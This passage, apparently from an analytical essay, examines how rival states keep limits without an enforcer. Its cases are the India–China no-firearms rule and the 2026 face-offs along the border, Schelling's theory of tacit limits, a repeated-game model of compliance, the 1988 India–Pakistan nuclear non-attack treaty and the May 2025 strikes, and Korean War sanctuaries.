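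Civilians have also lost access to areas near the LAC since 2020. According to Tushar Joshi, a research fellow at the Australia India Institute in Melbourne, the restrictions have affected the Changpa, herders in Ladakh whose goats produce pashmina wool. The Changpa depend on moving between pastures with the seasons, and they already lose many animals in winter for lack of grazing.

### The patrol arrangement of October 2024

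After September 2022, the talks stalled over the two remaining places, Depsang and Demchok. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China did not want to disengage there and wanted the rest of the relationship to move on. India insisted on complete disengagement, followed by de-escalation (sending the reinforcements home).

The two sides discussed a buffer zone at Depsang. The Wire reports that an Indian border police official told The Telegraph, a Kolkata newspaper, that China wanted a zone 15 to 20 kilometres wide on land India claims, and that India offered three or four kilometres. Hooda thought buffer zones were impractical in an area as large as Depsang. In December 2023 he suggested that the armies agree instead on where and how often each would patrol.

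The governments settled on something similar ten months later. On 21 October 2024 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced an agreement on "patrolling arrangements" that would lead to disengagement. Ray (2025), in *Can India and China Break Free from the Triangle of Conflict*, brings together what officials disclosed about it:

- Both armies would withdraw from their forward positions at Depsang and Demchok.
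- They would then coordinate their patrols in both areas so as to prevent face-offs.
- Chinese patrols could again visit Yangtse, at the other end of the border, "as before and not be blocked", according to one official source.

If that source is right, India got access in Ladakh partly by giving China access in Arunachal Pradesh. Such an exchange would be sensible, since each army would regain patrols it valued, but either government would find it awkward to admit.

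Coordinated patrols let both armies visit the same area at different times, while a buffer zone keeps both out. Coordinated patrols are easier to accept at home because each army can continue to assert its claim. But they require more trust, because both armies must follow the arrangement on every patrol. A patrol that runs late or strays from its route can cause the encounter the arrangement is meant to prevent.

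The agreement left much unresolved. Ray writes that several Chinese tents remained at strategic points around Demchok and that neither side significantly changed its troop numbers. In *Resumption of Indian Patrolling Along LAC Reduces Salience of Buffer Zones*, Deshpande (2024) expected Indian patrols to return to the older buffer zones as well, but noted that there was no word on whether those zones would remain.

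### The boundary talks of 2025 and 2026

After the standoff in Ladakh ended, the two governments returned to the boundary dispute. In August 2025, Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, in New Delhi. They agreed to set up an expert group on delimitation (agreeing on where the boundary runs) and a working group on managing the border in the meantime.

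ThePrint's *After Doval-Wang talks, India & China agree to go back to 2005* (2025) reports that the two countries also agreed to seek a settlement under "the 2005 agreement". This is the political agreement on guiding principles, not the 2005 Protocol, so returning to it did not change the patrol rules. According to ThePrint, China might want the agreement back because it sees it as a way to separate the border dispute from the rest of the relationship, while India might want it back because a clause protecting settled populations supports its claim to the town of Tawang.

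Doval and Wang met again on 25 August 2026 and discussed peace along the LAC and border delimitation, according to Hindustan Times' *India, China discuss peace along LAC, border delimitation* (2026). Doval attributed the return to normal relations to peace on the border. By then Indian media had been reporting trouble in Arunachal Pradesh for weeks.

### The face-offs of 2026

The reports centred on Taksing, a remote village near the LAC. In late June the Nah Welfare Society, a tribal organisation, alleged that the PLA had expanded its presence on land that local people used. The Indian army said reports of encroachment and Chinese camps had no basis, and on 8 August the state's chief minister, Pema Khandu, said there were no signs of encroachment. The Wire's *Chinese PLA Troops Denying Indian Forces Access to Key Areas in Arunachal* reports both these denials and a fact-finding team's contrary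 findings.

Indian and Chinese patrols met near Taksing in late July, about 2.5 kilometres inside territory that India controls, according to a ThePrint report summarised in Hiru News' *India says border peace critical to ties with China*. The Chinese withdrew but returned in early August. On 6 August, officials from both countries reviewed the situation at a regular meeting on border affairs. They agreed to keep using diplomatic channels and meetings of local commanders, NDTV (2026) reported.

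Some of the more extreme claims about Chinese incursions were false. According to Open Magazine's *Rijiju Rejects ‘60-Km China Incursion’ Claim, Flags PLA Activity on Arunachal Ridgelines* (2026), Kiren Rijiju, a national minister, visited the area and denied that the PLA had advanced 60 kilometres. But he acknowledged that Chinese activity on the upper ridgelines had increased and that the villagers' concerns were genuine. His account is more useful than the flat denials because a minister has little to gain by conceding this increase.

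On 22 October, Shatrujeet Kapur, head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, the paramilitary force that guards India's side of the LAC, confirmed the face-offs. He told his personnel that they had happened at several places in Arunachal Pradesh in recent days and were continuing. The next day, unnamed sources said he had been speaking of routine preparedness and had no specific incident in mind, according to IANS's *'No specific incident'* (2026).

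That explanation is hard to reconcile with his words, which referred to recent days and several locations. India's foreign ministry did not adopt it either. Its spokesman said the border "gets disturbed from time to time" when Chinese forces depart from established patrolling patterns, according to IANS's *Border situation gets disturbed when Chinese forces diverge from established patrolling patterns* (2026). China responded on 26 October that its soldiers were conducting routine patrols and had strictly followed the agreements, according to Free Press Journal's *China Responds To Reports Of India-China Border Face-Offs In Arunachal Pradesh* (2026). Neither foreign ministry denied that the patrols had met, so the face-offs almost certainly took place. It is much less clear how many there were and who had strayed.

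Senior commanders began talks on 6 and 7 September, just before President Xi's first visit to India in seven years. A later round lasted nearly ten days and had ended by 22 November, according to Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026). A source quoted in *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) said that de-escalation "was visible" on the ground, although Indian troops remained there in large numbers.

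Villagers near Taksing were still unhappy in early December. Some told the BBC that Chinese troops had occupied their grazing grounds and kept them from retrieving their yaks. Mehta (2026) notes in the Free Press Journal article *‘We Want To Take Our Land Back’* that nobody has verified their account.

Bhattacharjya writes that residents had also seen Chinese graffiti since July. The 2005 Protocol forbids patrols in a face-off from putting up marks or signs on the spot. Chinese soldiers broke this rule if they painted a rock in front of an Indian patrol, but the wording arguably does not apply if nobody else was there. The rule's purpose, to prevent quarrels over such marks, applies in both cases.

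Governments can also mark their claims on maps, which the Protocol does not cover. In 2026 India fixed standard names for 27 places in Arunachal Pradesh and 28 in Ladakh, and China's foreign ministry called the Ladakh names "illegal and void". In October India's spokesman said the two sides had agreed to discuss how to improve their understanding of the LAC "in appropriate areas". That would cautiously resume work they abandoned in the early 2000s.

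### The clash at Yangtse

Yangtse is a high plateau in the Tawang district of Arunachal Pradesh, and Indian troops hold the ridge above it. According to Indian accounts, about 300 Chinese soldiers climbed towards two Indian posts there before dawn on 9 December 2022, and some 50 Indian soldiers formed a human chain to stop them. The two sides argued, then threw stones, and a second group of Chinese soldiers came forward with nail-studded clubs and taser guns. Indian reinforcements arrived within half an hour, and the Chinese withdrew after about an hour of fighting. The PLA said its men were on a routine patrol and the Indians had crossed the line.

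Hooda writes that both sides suffered severe injuries. One estimate in the Indian press was that 34 Indians and nearly 40 Chinese were injured, but China has not released a figure. Six badly injured Indians were flown to hospital. Neither government reported any deaths or gunfire. Local commanders met two days later.

Since June 2020, Indian orders had allowed soldiers to fire if their lives were in danger, and some of the men at Yangtse could surely have said theirs were. They did not fire, which is some evidence that the practice of not shooting in a face-off recovered after the warning shots of 2020. Because India's looser orders were still in force, it also weakens the idea that those orders caused the 2020 shots.

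### Did the ban reduce violence or change its form?

Soldiers on this border have become better equipped for fighting without guns. They used fists and stones in the early brawls at Pangong Tso and clubs and iron rods at Galwan, and the PLA brought tasers to Yangtse. After the Yangtse clash, Indian military sources said their soldiers had no tasers but were otherwise at least as well equipped as the PLA.

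Units have changed along with equipment. Kapur told his personnel that a new combat unit, the Shaurya Commandos, had shown its abilities in the face-offs of 2026, and that every border battalion would get some of these commandos. They are presumably good at pushing and grappling, since troops are not supposed to shoot in these face-offs.

The two armies seem to have shifted their rivalry to means that the no-fire rule doesn't ban. The 2005 Protocol's ban on force also covers clubs, but both armies have treated the ban on gunfire as more serious and have prepared to break the Protocol by fighting without guns.

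The timing suggests that the ban on gunfire shaped the fighting but didn't cause it. If the ban alone caused brawls, they should have become common soon after 1996. Hooda says that when patrols met in the 1990s and 2000s, each side claimed to be on its own territory, and then both went home. He says these encounters began to get worse in 2013. Indian counts of Chinese transgressions rose from 213 in 2011 to 663 in 2019, an increase he attributes only partly to better surveillance. So the armies were meeting more often and with less patience.

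The fights that resulted were less deadly than the earlier ones with guns. At least 24 men died at Galwan, while 88 died on the Indian side alone in 1967. Apparently no one died at Yangtse. The comparison is rough because the fights differed in length, number of men and terrain. Still, fights without guns are likely to kill fewer people, because a man with a club can hurt only one person at a time and has to stand within reach of the other side.

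The no-firearms rules may also have led both sides to keep more troops near the border. A platoon with machine guns can hold a ridge against many attackers, but a platoon that is not allowed to shoot needs enough men to block them physically, and reinforcements nearby. At Yangtse, about 50 Indian soldiers could not stop some 300 Chinese soldiers until help came. Hooda estimated at the end of 2023 that each side had 50,000 to 60,000 troops deployed along the frontier. Both sides also brought tanks and artillery. Numerical ceilings might have kept these away, but the two countries never set any under the 1996 Agreement.

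The firearms ban can explain only part of this build-up. Both countries were building roads long before Galwan, and each would want tanks near a disputed border whether or not its patrols carried guns. The deaths of 20 Indian soldiers in 2020 also gave India a strong reason to reinforce. Hooda regards India's shift of forces to the north as permanent.

China may since have reduced its troop numbers. India's defence ministry said in an annual report released on 14 September 2026 that PLA deployment had fallen significantly during 2025 (Pasricha 2026, *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*). The ministry counted ten forces the size of a combined-arms brigade along the LAC and apparently ten more in training areas. Under the 1996 Agreement, a brigade is about 5,000 troops, so the ten along the LAC would total 50,000, which is no lower than the bottom of Hooda's range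 for 2023. Either the Chinese brigades are well below that strength, or earlier estimates were too low, or the reduction was modest.

The face-offs that began in July 2026 do not contradict the ministry, because its figures are for 2025 and a patrol needs a few dozen men rather than a brigade. Pasricha also reports that India is speeding up work on roads and tunnels, and that China has expanded its own. Better roads let withdrawn troops return faster, so a withdrawal matters less than it used to. India is also adding drones and underground shelters, according to Outlook India's *India-China Border Tensions* (2026).

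### Did China exploit the rule, or did the rule prevent a war?

Many Indian critics think China took advantage of India's restraint. An army that expects no gunfire can send a crowd of men onto disputed ground at little risk. The defenders must then let them stay, force them off without guns, or fire the first shot and take the blame. General Naravane faced this choice at Rechin La in 2020. Hooda accuses China of flagrantly violating the agreements and using limited military actions to keep up pressure on India, but he does not single out the ban on gunfire.

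The buffer zones give this view some support, since India lost patrol access after China advanced in 2020. But India also took advantage of the no-firearms rule. When it occupied the Kailash heights, the PLA fired warning shots but did not attack. The rule favours whichever army moves first, and in recent years that has more often been China, at least according to the Indian accounts that make up most of the record.

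The opposing view is that the rule kept these confrontations from becoming a war. Narasimhan, the retired Indian general, argued this after Galwan. Hooda credits the agreements with two decades of calm, although the governments never carried out some of the main clauses. He thinks the two sides narrowly avoided escalation at Yangtse.

It is difficult to show that the no-firearms rule prevented any particular war. The two armies shelled each other for days in 1967 and still stopped, so gunfire on this border does not inevitably lead to war. There is much better evidence that the rule saved lives and gave the governments fewer crises to control. The rule can have done this and still made confrontations more likely, because making them less deadly also makes them less risky to start. Buffer zones and coordinated patrols address that risk directly by restricting troops' advances. However, they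 cover only the places where the two governments have agreed on them, and the known buffer zones are all in Ladakh, far from Taksing.

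## When does a limit between rivals hold without an enforcer?

No court or inspector makes India and China keep the no-fire rule, and no stronger country punishes them for breaking it. Rivals can still keep such a limit if both recognise it without much discussion, and if each expects to lose more from the limit's collapse than it would gain by breaking the limit first. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how rivals come to recognise the same limit. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, shows when each rival does better by keeping it.

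Much of Schelling's argument is about tacit limits, which rivals keep without a written agreement because each expects the other to keep them. India and China wrote part of the no-fire rule into a treaty. But their soldiers also follow it where the two-kilometre ban, read literally, doesn't apply, so in practice it works much like a tacit limit.

### Limits that both sides can guess

Schelling began with people who want to coordinate but cannot talk. He asked a small and admittedly unscientific sample to imagine meeting someone in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They picked what they thought the other person would pick.

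Another of his puzzles is closer to a border dispute. Two commanders each want to occupy as much land as possible without a fight, but must send their troops to a line on a map without consulting each other. They avoid a clash only if they choose practically the same line. Of the 22 people who played one commander, 14 drew their line exactly along a river, and most of those who played the other did the same. The 15 players across both groups who did not follow the river drew 14 different lines.

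The river may leave one commander with much less land, but he accepts it as the line because he can't propose a fairer one that his rival would also think of. Schelling concludes that when rivals can't negotiate fully, the limit they settle on has to differ in kind from the alternatives, not just in degree, and that they must be ready to accept a limit that treats them unequally. India seems to have accepted such a limit, since the no-fire rule favours whichever army moves first.

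His main example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. They could have tried to use it only against soldiers, in defence or after a warning, and some of these limits might have been fairer than a total ban. But a total ban leaves nothing to work out, while a partial limit makes enemies guess each other's answers about how much gas is allowed, where and in what circumstances. They will probably guess differently, and after one failed attempt they may not trust any limit at all.

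Schelling extended the argument to nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). He argued that once a country has used ten nuclear weapons, it has no obvious reason to stop before the eleventh. The United States used none in the Korean War, and he thought this precedent made later use less likely. He also remarked that street gangs may agree to fight "with fists and stones but not knives or guns", much as Indian and Chinese soldiers did half a century later.

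He gave treaties a modest role. He thought the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had outlawed chemical weapons in war, offered the enemies a ready-made limit that each could keep as long as the other did, but he did not think it explained why they held back. The 1996 Agreement may have offered India and China the same kind of limit.

### Why some wartime limits failed

Even a simple limit can fail. Italy used gas against Ethiopians in 1936 and Japan used it against the Chinese, according to EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath*, a review of a history of Allied policy on gas. "No gas" was as clear a limit in those wars as in Europe. The Axis powers probably held back against their Western enemies because they knew those enemies had gas too, whereas Ethiopia could not retaliate with it.

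The First World War gives better support to Schelling's view that detailed limits are fragile. The Hague Convention of 1899 banned projectiles that spread poison gas. Morrow (2009) recounts in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* that the German army instead released gas from cylinders at Ypres in 1915 and claimed that it had not violated the treaty. The British and French responded with cylinders of their own. The ban on gas shells collapsed in February 1916, less than a year after Ypres, when France became the first to fire them.

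The American political scientist James Morrow also tested such limits statistically. He coded how each side treated each enemy, issue by issue, in the wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Of the 947 cases, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 6 per cent showed none, and the rest fell in between. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. The record on gas may be good partly because many states had none to use.

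The two sides also tended to behave alike. Morrow rated compliance on a four-level scale, and in over 90 per cent of the cases the enemies were no more than one level apart, as one would expect if each was responding to the other. Treaties made little difference on their own, but Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, reports that this reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty.

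Morrow attributes the gap between issues to some rules being easier for individuals to break. A soldier can't use gas unless his commanders supply it, but any soldier with a rifle can kill a prisoner. When one does, the enemy has to guess whether the government ordered it, and may punish a government that was trying to comply.

On this reasoning, the no-fire rule should be harder to keep than a ban on gas, because one frightened soldier can break it. Standing orders and unloaded rifles reduce this danger.

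Legro (1995) offers a different explanation in *Cooperation under Fire*. He studied British and German restraint in submarine warfare, the bombing of cities and chemical warfare. He argues that each military's beliefs and customs about how to fight mattered more than the balance of power or international norms.

Wikisum's *Legro*, a set of anonymous student notes on an earlier article by Legro, gives examples. When German aircraft missed a target and dropped bombs on London, Churchill sent bombers to Berlin. Hitler had ignored similar British mistakes because the German air force was less keen on bombing cities. Neither country used the available pretexts to start gas warfare, which didn't suit the way either preferred to fight.

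The notes are a weak source for the details, but if Legro is right, some limits that seem to depend on fear of retaliation may last because neither army much wants to break them.

Another weakness, according to the 2021 chapter *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion*, is that bargaining presupposes a shared process for reaching agreements, which the enemies in many wars lack. This objection is less serious for India and China, whose officers hold flag meetings and whose diplomats kept talking throughout the 2020 crisis.

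### When does keeping the limit pay?

In the simplest model, two states face each other in round after round, and in each round each state either keeps the limit or breaks it. The result depends on four numbers:

- R is a state's payoff per round while both comply.
- T is its payoff in the one round when it breaks the limit and the other state still complies.
- P is its payoff per round after the limit has collapsed.
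- d, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next round. If d is 0.8, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 8 now.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Suppose that each state complies until the other breaks the limit, and that neither ever complies again after that. The condition for compliance then follows in five steps:

1. A state that always complies gets R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − d).
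2. A state that breaks the limit now gets T + dP + d²P + …, which adds up to T + dP/(1 − d).
3. Compliance pays if R/(1 − d) is at least T + dP/(1 − d).
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives d(T − P) ≥ T − R.
5. Compliance therefore pays if d is at least (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A state that breaks the limit gets 5 instead of 3 once, a gain of 2, and then 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. If it gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one, the later losses together are at least as large as the gain. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real payoffs for India and China.

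The rivalry may also end, leaving no later round in which to punish anyone. Laboratory experiments imitate this with games that continue after each round with a fixed, known probability, as Frechette and Yuksel (2016) describe. If the chance of ending is h per round, the next round happens with probability 1 − h, so d(1 − h) replaces d in the condition. With d = 0.8, the limit holds only while 0.8(1 − h) is at least 0.5, so h can be at most 0.375. If h were 0.5, complying would be worth 5 and breaking the limit about 5.7.

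A war that one side is about to win is like a game with a high h. Morrow argues that the side closest to victory is most tempted to break a limit, since a defeated enemy can't retaliate. His own example of Iraq, which used gas against Iran as its position weakened, shows that desperate states break limits too. On the Himalayan border h is probably low, because neither country can expect to defeat the other so completely that their patrols never meet again.

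Meeting the condition makes a limit possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to break the limit, and complying alone is worse than both breaking it, both will break it. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) surveys laboratory experiments and finds that people cooperate more often when cooperation can last in theory. Two rivals can't work out from the equations which limit to keep, but Schelling's idea of an obvious stopping place helps explain how they might settle on one.

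### What mistaken alarms do

In the model so far, each state knows whether the other has complied. Suppose instead that each round carries a chance e that one state wrongly concludes that the other has broken the limit, and both then stop complying for good. The condition becomes d(1 − h)(1 − e) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), so mistaken alarms weaken the limit just as a possible end to the rivalry does. With d = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, the limit still holds if one of these chances is 25 per cent and the other is zero, because 0.8 × 0.75 is 0.6. If both are 25 per cent, the product falls to 0.45 and a state gains more by breaking the limit than by complying.

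Two states that both want to keep a limit can also lose it by accident. If each round carries a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm that ends it, the limit has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 rounds.

A milder response, such as suspending the limit for a fixed number of rounds, would let the rivals recover from mistakes. But the suspension has to last long enough to deter real breaches. With the same payoffs and d = 0.8, the state that broke the limit loses 1.6 in present value from one round of suspension, which is less than the 2 it gained. It loses 2.88 from two rounds, which is more than it gained. Morrow describes the same dilemma in wartime, when a harsh response can start a spiral of retaliation and a weak one can invite more violations.

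India and China have been forgiving when their border rules were broken. After the warning shots of September 2020, their foreign ministers recommitted to the existing agreements within days. Schelling thought rivals might respect a limit partly because they could not be sure of finding another in time if it broke. On this border, once soldiers had started firing, they seem to have quickly settled on not firing at people, so a limit can sometimes fail in stages.

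### Five properties, scored on the border

The theory and the wartime cases suggest five properties that help a limit last. The scores for the no-fire rule are judgements rather than measurements.

| Property | Why it helps | Score for the no-fire rule |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp line | Both sides know what counts as a breach | High |
| A visible breach | Neither side misses real breaches or imagines false ones | Medium |
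| Agreed geography | Both sides know where the limit applies | Low |
| A low cost of compliance | The gain from breaking the limit, T − R, stays small | High in quiet years, low in a crisis |
| The ability to answer a breach later | Breaking the limit brings lasting losses | High |

The no-firearms rule is clear because a soldier has either fired his rifle or he hasn't. The 2005 Protocol's ban on all force is vaguer, and that was the one soldiers broke at Galwan. Schelling's theory would predict that the clearer rule would hold better, though the soldiers may have just been more afraid of guns than of clubs. Warning shots like those fired in 2020 make the no-firearms rule less clear.

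Breaches are only partly visible. Everyone nearby can hear a shot, so detecting one doesn't require an inspector. But the sound doesn't reveal whether an officer gave the order, and after the shots of 7 September 2020 each government blamed the other. Morrow expects less compliance where monitoring is costly or control is decentralised, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of his work in The New Rambler. Both problems arise when small patrols meet on remote ridges.

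The no-firearms rule is weakest on geography, because the two governments disagree about where the Line of Actual Control runs, whereas both sides in the Korean War could identify the Yalu River. Applying the rule wherever patrols meet solves this problem for gunfire but not for advances, because neither army can tell the other where to stop without reopening the dispute over the line. The buffer zone at Pangong Tso, between Fingers 3 and 8, is more like the river in Schelling's example, because both armies can recognise its edges.

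The no-firearms rule is easy to follow in most years because an army that doesn't shoot can still patrol, build roads or send more men. In another passage that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling mentions firms that compete by advertising but not by cutting prices. Clubs have similarly let the two armies fight without firearms, though with far more bloodshed.

The limit becomes much harder to keep for a soldier whose attackers are beating him to death, or for a general who sees tanks climbing towards his troops. Since 2020, India's orders have let soldiers fire when their lives are in danger. This makes the rule easier to follow but less clear, because the other army can't easily judge whether a soldier really feared for his life.

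The Chinese and Indian armies can each retaliate later if the other breaks the no-firearms rules, because their patrols will keep meeting and neither army could disarm the other by shooting first. Each has tens of thousands of troops and plenty of artillery in the region. Ethiopia in 1936 had no comparable way to punish Italy for using gas.

When one side seizes a ridge, the other has a harder time responding without opening fire. In August 2020, India managed to respond to Chinese advances because it found valuable heights that the PLA had not yet occupied.

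## Have nuclear-armed rivals agreed to spare particular targets?

In a 1988 treaty, India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January they tell each other where those installations are. In the Korean War, the United States and the Soviet Union spared some targets without any agreement. American bombers mostly left the air bases in Manchuria alone, although Soviet pilots were secretly flying from them. These are limits on targets, whereas the no-firearms rule on the China–India border is a limit on weapons.

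### The agreement of 1988

In June 1981 Israeli jets bombed Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq, and Pakistan feared that its own enrichment plants would be next. In Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that if India bombed the nuclear sites in Islamabad, Pakistan would bomb those in Mumbai, according to *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024). India was nervous too, because the United States was supplying Pakistan with F-16 fighters that could reach Indian reactors, according to *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024). In December 1985 the countries' leaders, Rajiv Gandhi and Zia-ul-Haq, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their diplomats took three years to turn the promise into a treaty.

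The treaty has three short articles, which Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces. Under Article I, neither country may undertake, encourage or take part in "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other. The definition of an installation is broad:

- nuclear power reactors and research reactors
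- plants for fuel fabrication, uranium enrichment, isotope separation and reprocessing
- any other installation with fresh or irradiated nuclear fuel and materials "in any form"
- establishments that store significant quantities of radioactive material

Civilian and military sites have the same protection. A warhead store probably falls under the third item of the definition, since warheads contain nuclear material, but the text does not mention weapons, which neither government admitted to having in 1988. An air base or headquarters with no nuclear material is not covered.

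Akhtar and Neog point out that the ban has no exceptions. The 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect only nuclear power stations, and only under certain conditions.

### Lists without inspectors

Under Article II, each government must give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January, and again whenever anything changes. The treaty came into force in January 1991, and the governments first exchanged lists a year later.

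Neither India nor Pakistan may inspect the other's sites. According to Mehmood, Pakistan wanted the treaty to include a clause on regular contacts about how it was working. India suspected that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce mutual inspections, and Pakistan dropped it. The treaty also has no commission to hear complaints.

Outsiders can't check whether the lists are complete, because the governments keep them confidential and only the 1999 lists are public. A week after the first exchange, a news agency quoted unnamed Pakistani officials as saying that India had left out important sites, but neither government confirmed it. Mehmood argues that an incomplete list would not violate the treaty, because Article II lets each government choose what to include. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which requires each country to report "its nuclear installations and facilities" just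 after defining them broadly. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) also describes the duty as covering the installations that fall within the definition. But Mehmood may well be right that in practice each government chooses what to include, since neither has ever publicly accused the other of omitting anything.

Article I protects any installation in the other country, whether or not it is on the list. In practice, though, an air force can't deliberately avoid a site it doesn't know about. Mehmood says the status of unlisted sites is one of the questions the two governments have yet to settle.

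The coordinates are also imprecise. In the 1999 lists, the governments gave degrees and minutes but no seconds. A minute of latitude is a little under two kilometres, so rounding alone can misplace a site by about one kilometre. Mehmood thinks the real uncertainty is a radius of three to six kilometres, which at the upper end covers about 113 square kilometres. He also thinks that for some sensitive sites the governments give the position of a nearby town. The imprecision makes the list nearly useless for aiming at a bunker, but it also makes the bunker harder to avoid. Mehmood presumes that both armed forces programme the coordinates into their weapons as places not to hit, but he offers no evidence.

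India proposed in 1994 and 1998 to extend the ban on attacking nuclear installations to cities and economic targets, but Pakistan refused. In 1994 it replied that India should first pull back troops and long-range weapons from the border. Pakistan has the weaker army and relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation, including against cities, to deter an Indian invasion. The two countries could agree on nuclear installations because both had vulnerable ones and neither needed to threaten the other's reactors to feel safe.

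### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck what it described as terrorist sites in Pakistan. The two countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), this was the first time India had used cruise missiles against Pakistan or Pakistan had fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India.

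Neither government has accused the other of deliberately destroying a nuclear installation in those four days, but India hit two air bases close to sensitive sites.

One of them was Nur Khan, near the Pakistani capital and just over a mile from the organisation that oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces. The strike particularly worried senior American officials, according to press reports cited in the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. American political scientist Christopher Clary said in a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld that it may have seemed more dangerous than India intended. The 1988 treaty didn't apply, because a headquarters without nuclear material doesn't count as an installation under it. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) uses the term "inadvertent escalation" for a deliberate act that crosses a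 line the attacker didn't realise the other side had drawn. If Clary is right, the Nur Khan strike was close to being an example.

The other base was at Sargodha, about ten kilometres from the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is widely thought to store nuclear warheads in reinforced caves. Pictures of smoke over the hills started rumours that India had bombed them. On 12 May Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who was in charge of India's air operations, denied it. He thanked a reporter for telling him that the hills housed nuclear installations, and The Wire quotes him as adding, "We did not know about it." He was probably joking, but taken literally, his remark would mean that the hills were not on Pakistan's list.

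The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that no radiation had leaked from any Pakistani nuclear facility, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025). That makes serious damage to a reactor or fuel store unlikely, but a munition could hit a hillside without releasing radiation. In July, satellite-image analyst Damien Symon published an image that he said showed where an Indian strike had landed in the hills. Business Today (2025) took the image as a sign that India might have fired a deliberate warning shot.

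In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer during the fighting, offered another explanation. He said India had sent loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they find a target and then dive at it, to look for radars around Sargodha. They could stay up for about two hours, and any that found no target would come down somewhere (The Week, 2026). Chauhan thought one must have hit a hill.

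Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) "categorically" rejected Chauhan's claims and said that no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure had been compromised. The statement about assets and infrastructure would still be true if a drone had hit bare rock. Chauhan's account also contradicts part of Bharti's. Chauhan said Bharti had rightly denied *targeting* the hills, but Bharti had denied hitting them.

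Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian major general, said the hills were hit "very, very accurately", according to Prokerala's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026), but accuracy can't be judged without knowing the intended target. Katoch also said the United States had taken little interest in the fighting before this incident, although its secretary of state had been telephoning both governments since 6 May. Something Indian probably landed in the Kirana Hills, but the public evidence doesn't show whether this was intentional.

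If Chauhan is right, India did not break the treaty, which forbids only actions "aimed at" damaging an installation. McClafferty would class an unintended hit as accidental escalation, which threats can't deter because nobody chooses it. Better procedures can reduce the risk. For example, an air force could refuse to send drones with two hours of fuel to search for targets ten kilometres from a suspected warhead store, though the treaty does not require this.

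On 1 January 2026 India and Pakistan exchanged lists as usual, even though relations had been in a "deep freeze" since the fighting, as Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) put it. It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). This is modest evidence of restraint, because handing over a list takes little effort but refusing would have alarmed the other side.

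### Manchuria and the hidden pilots

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ten months before the Korean War began. After China entered the war in the autumn of 1950, Soviet squadrons flew MiG-15 fighters from airfields around Antung, on the Chinese bank of the Yalu River, to fight American aircraft. American pilots could see the MiGs parked across the river.

General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, wanted to bomb these bases and complained publicly that the enemy had a sanctuary. President Truman refused. When American bombers attacked the bridges over the Yalu, they had orders to hit only the Korean half. American fighters sometimes broke the limit by chasing MiGs into China, and their commanders often ignored the violations. The limit was also conditional, since from April 1951 MacArthur's successor, Matthew Ridgway, had authority to strike the Manchurian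 bases if a major air attack came from outside Korea.

Soviet and Chinese aircraft also held back. They did not attack the port of Pusan, which was crowded with American supplies, or the American bases in Japan. This was partly because MiGs had a short range, and American bombers kept wrecking the North Korean airfields that the MiGs would have needed to reach farther south.

Moscow hid its part in the air war over Korea. Soviet pilots wore Chinese uniforms, and their aircraft had Chinese or North Korean markings. They had orders not to fly over the sea or near the front, where the Americans might capture them. They were also supposed to speak Chinese or Korean on the radio, but in combat they shouted in Russian, and American listeners heard them. An American intelligence estimate of July 1952 described a de facto air war between the United Nations forces and the Soviet Union, but Washington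 did not tell the public.

Each government could therefore see what the other was doing. Moscow knew the bases were still standing and could follow the American press debate about bombing them. Washington knew about the pilots from the radio and could infer from the restrictions on their flights that Stalin wanted to limit the fighting.

### Why both governments kept quiet

The American political scientist Austin Carson explains the silence in *Secret Wars* (2018), arguing that rivals sometimes collude to hide an intervention because publicity would make the war harder to limit. Congress and the public would have demanded retaliation if Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, and Stalin would have found it more humiliating to back down if he had admitted the pilots' involvement. Carson compares the rivals to two performers who both know what is happening backstage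 but hide it from the audience, an image he borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman.

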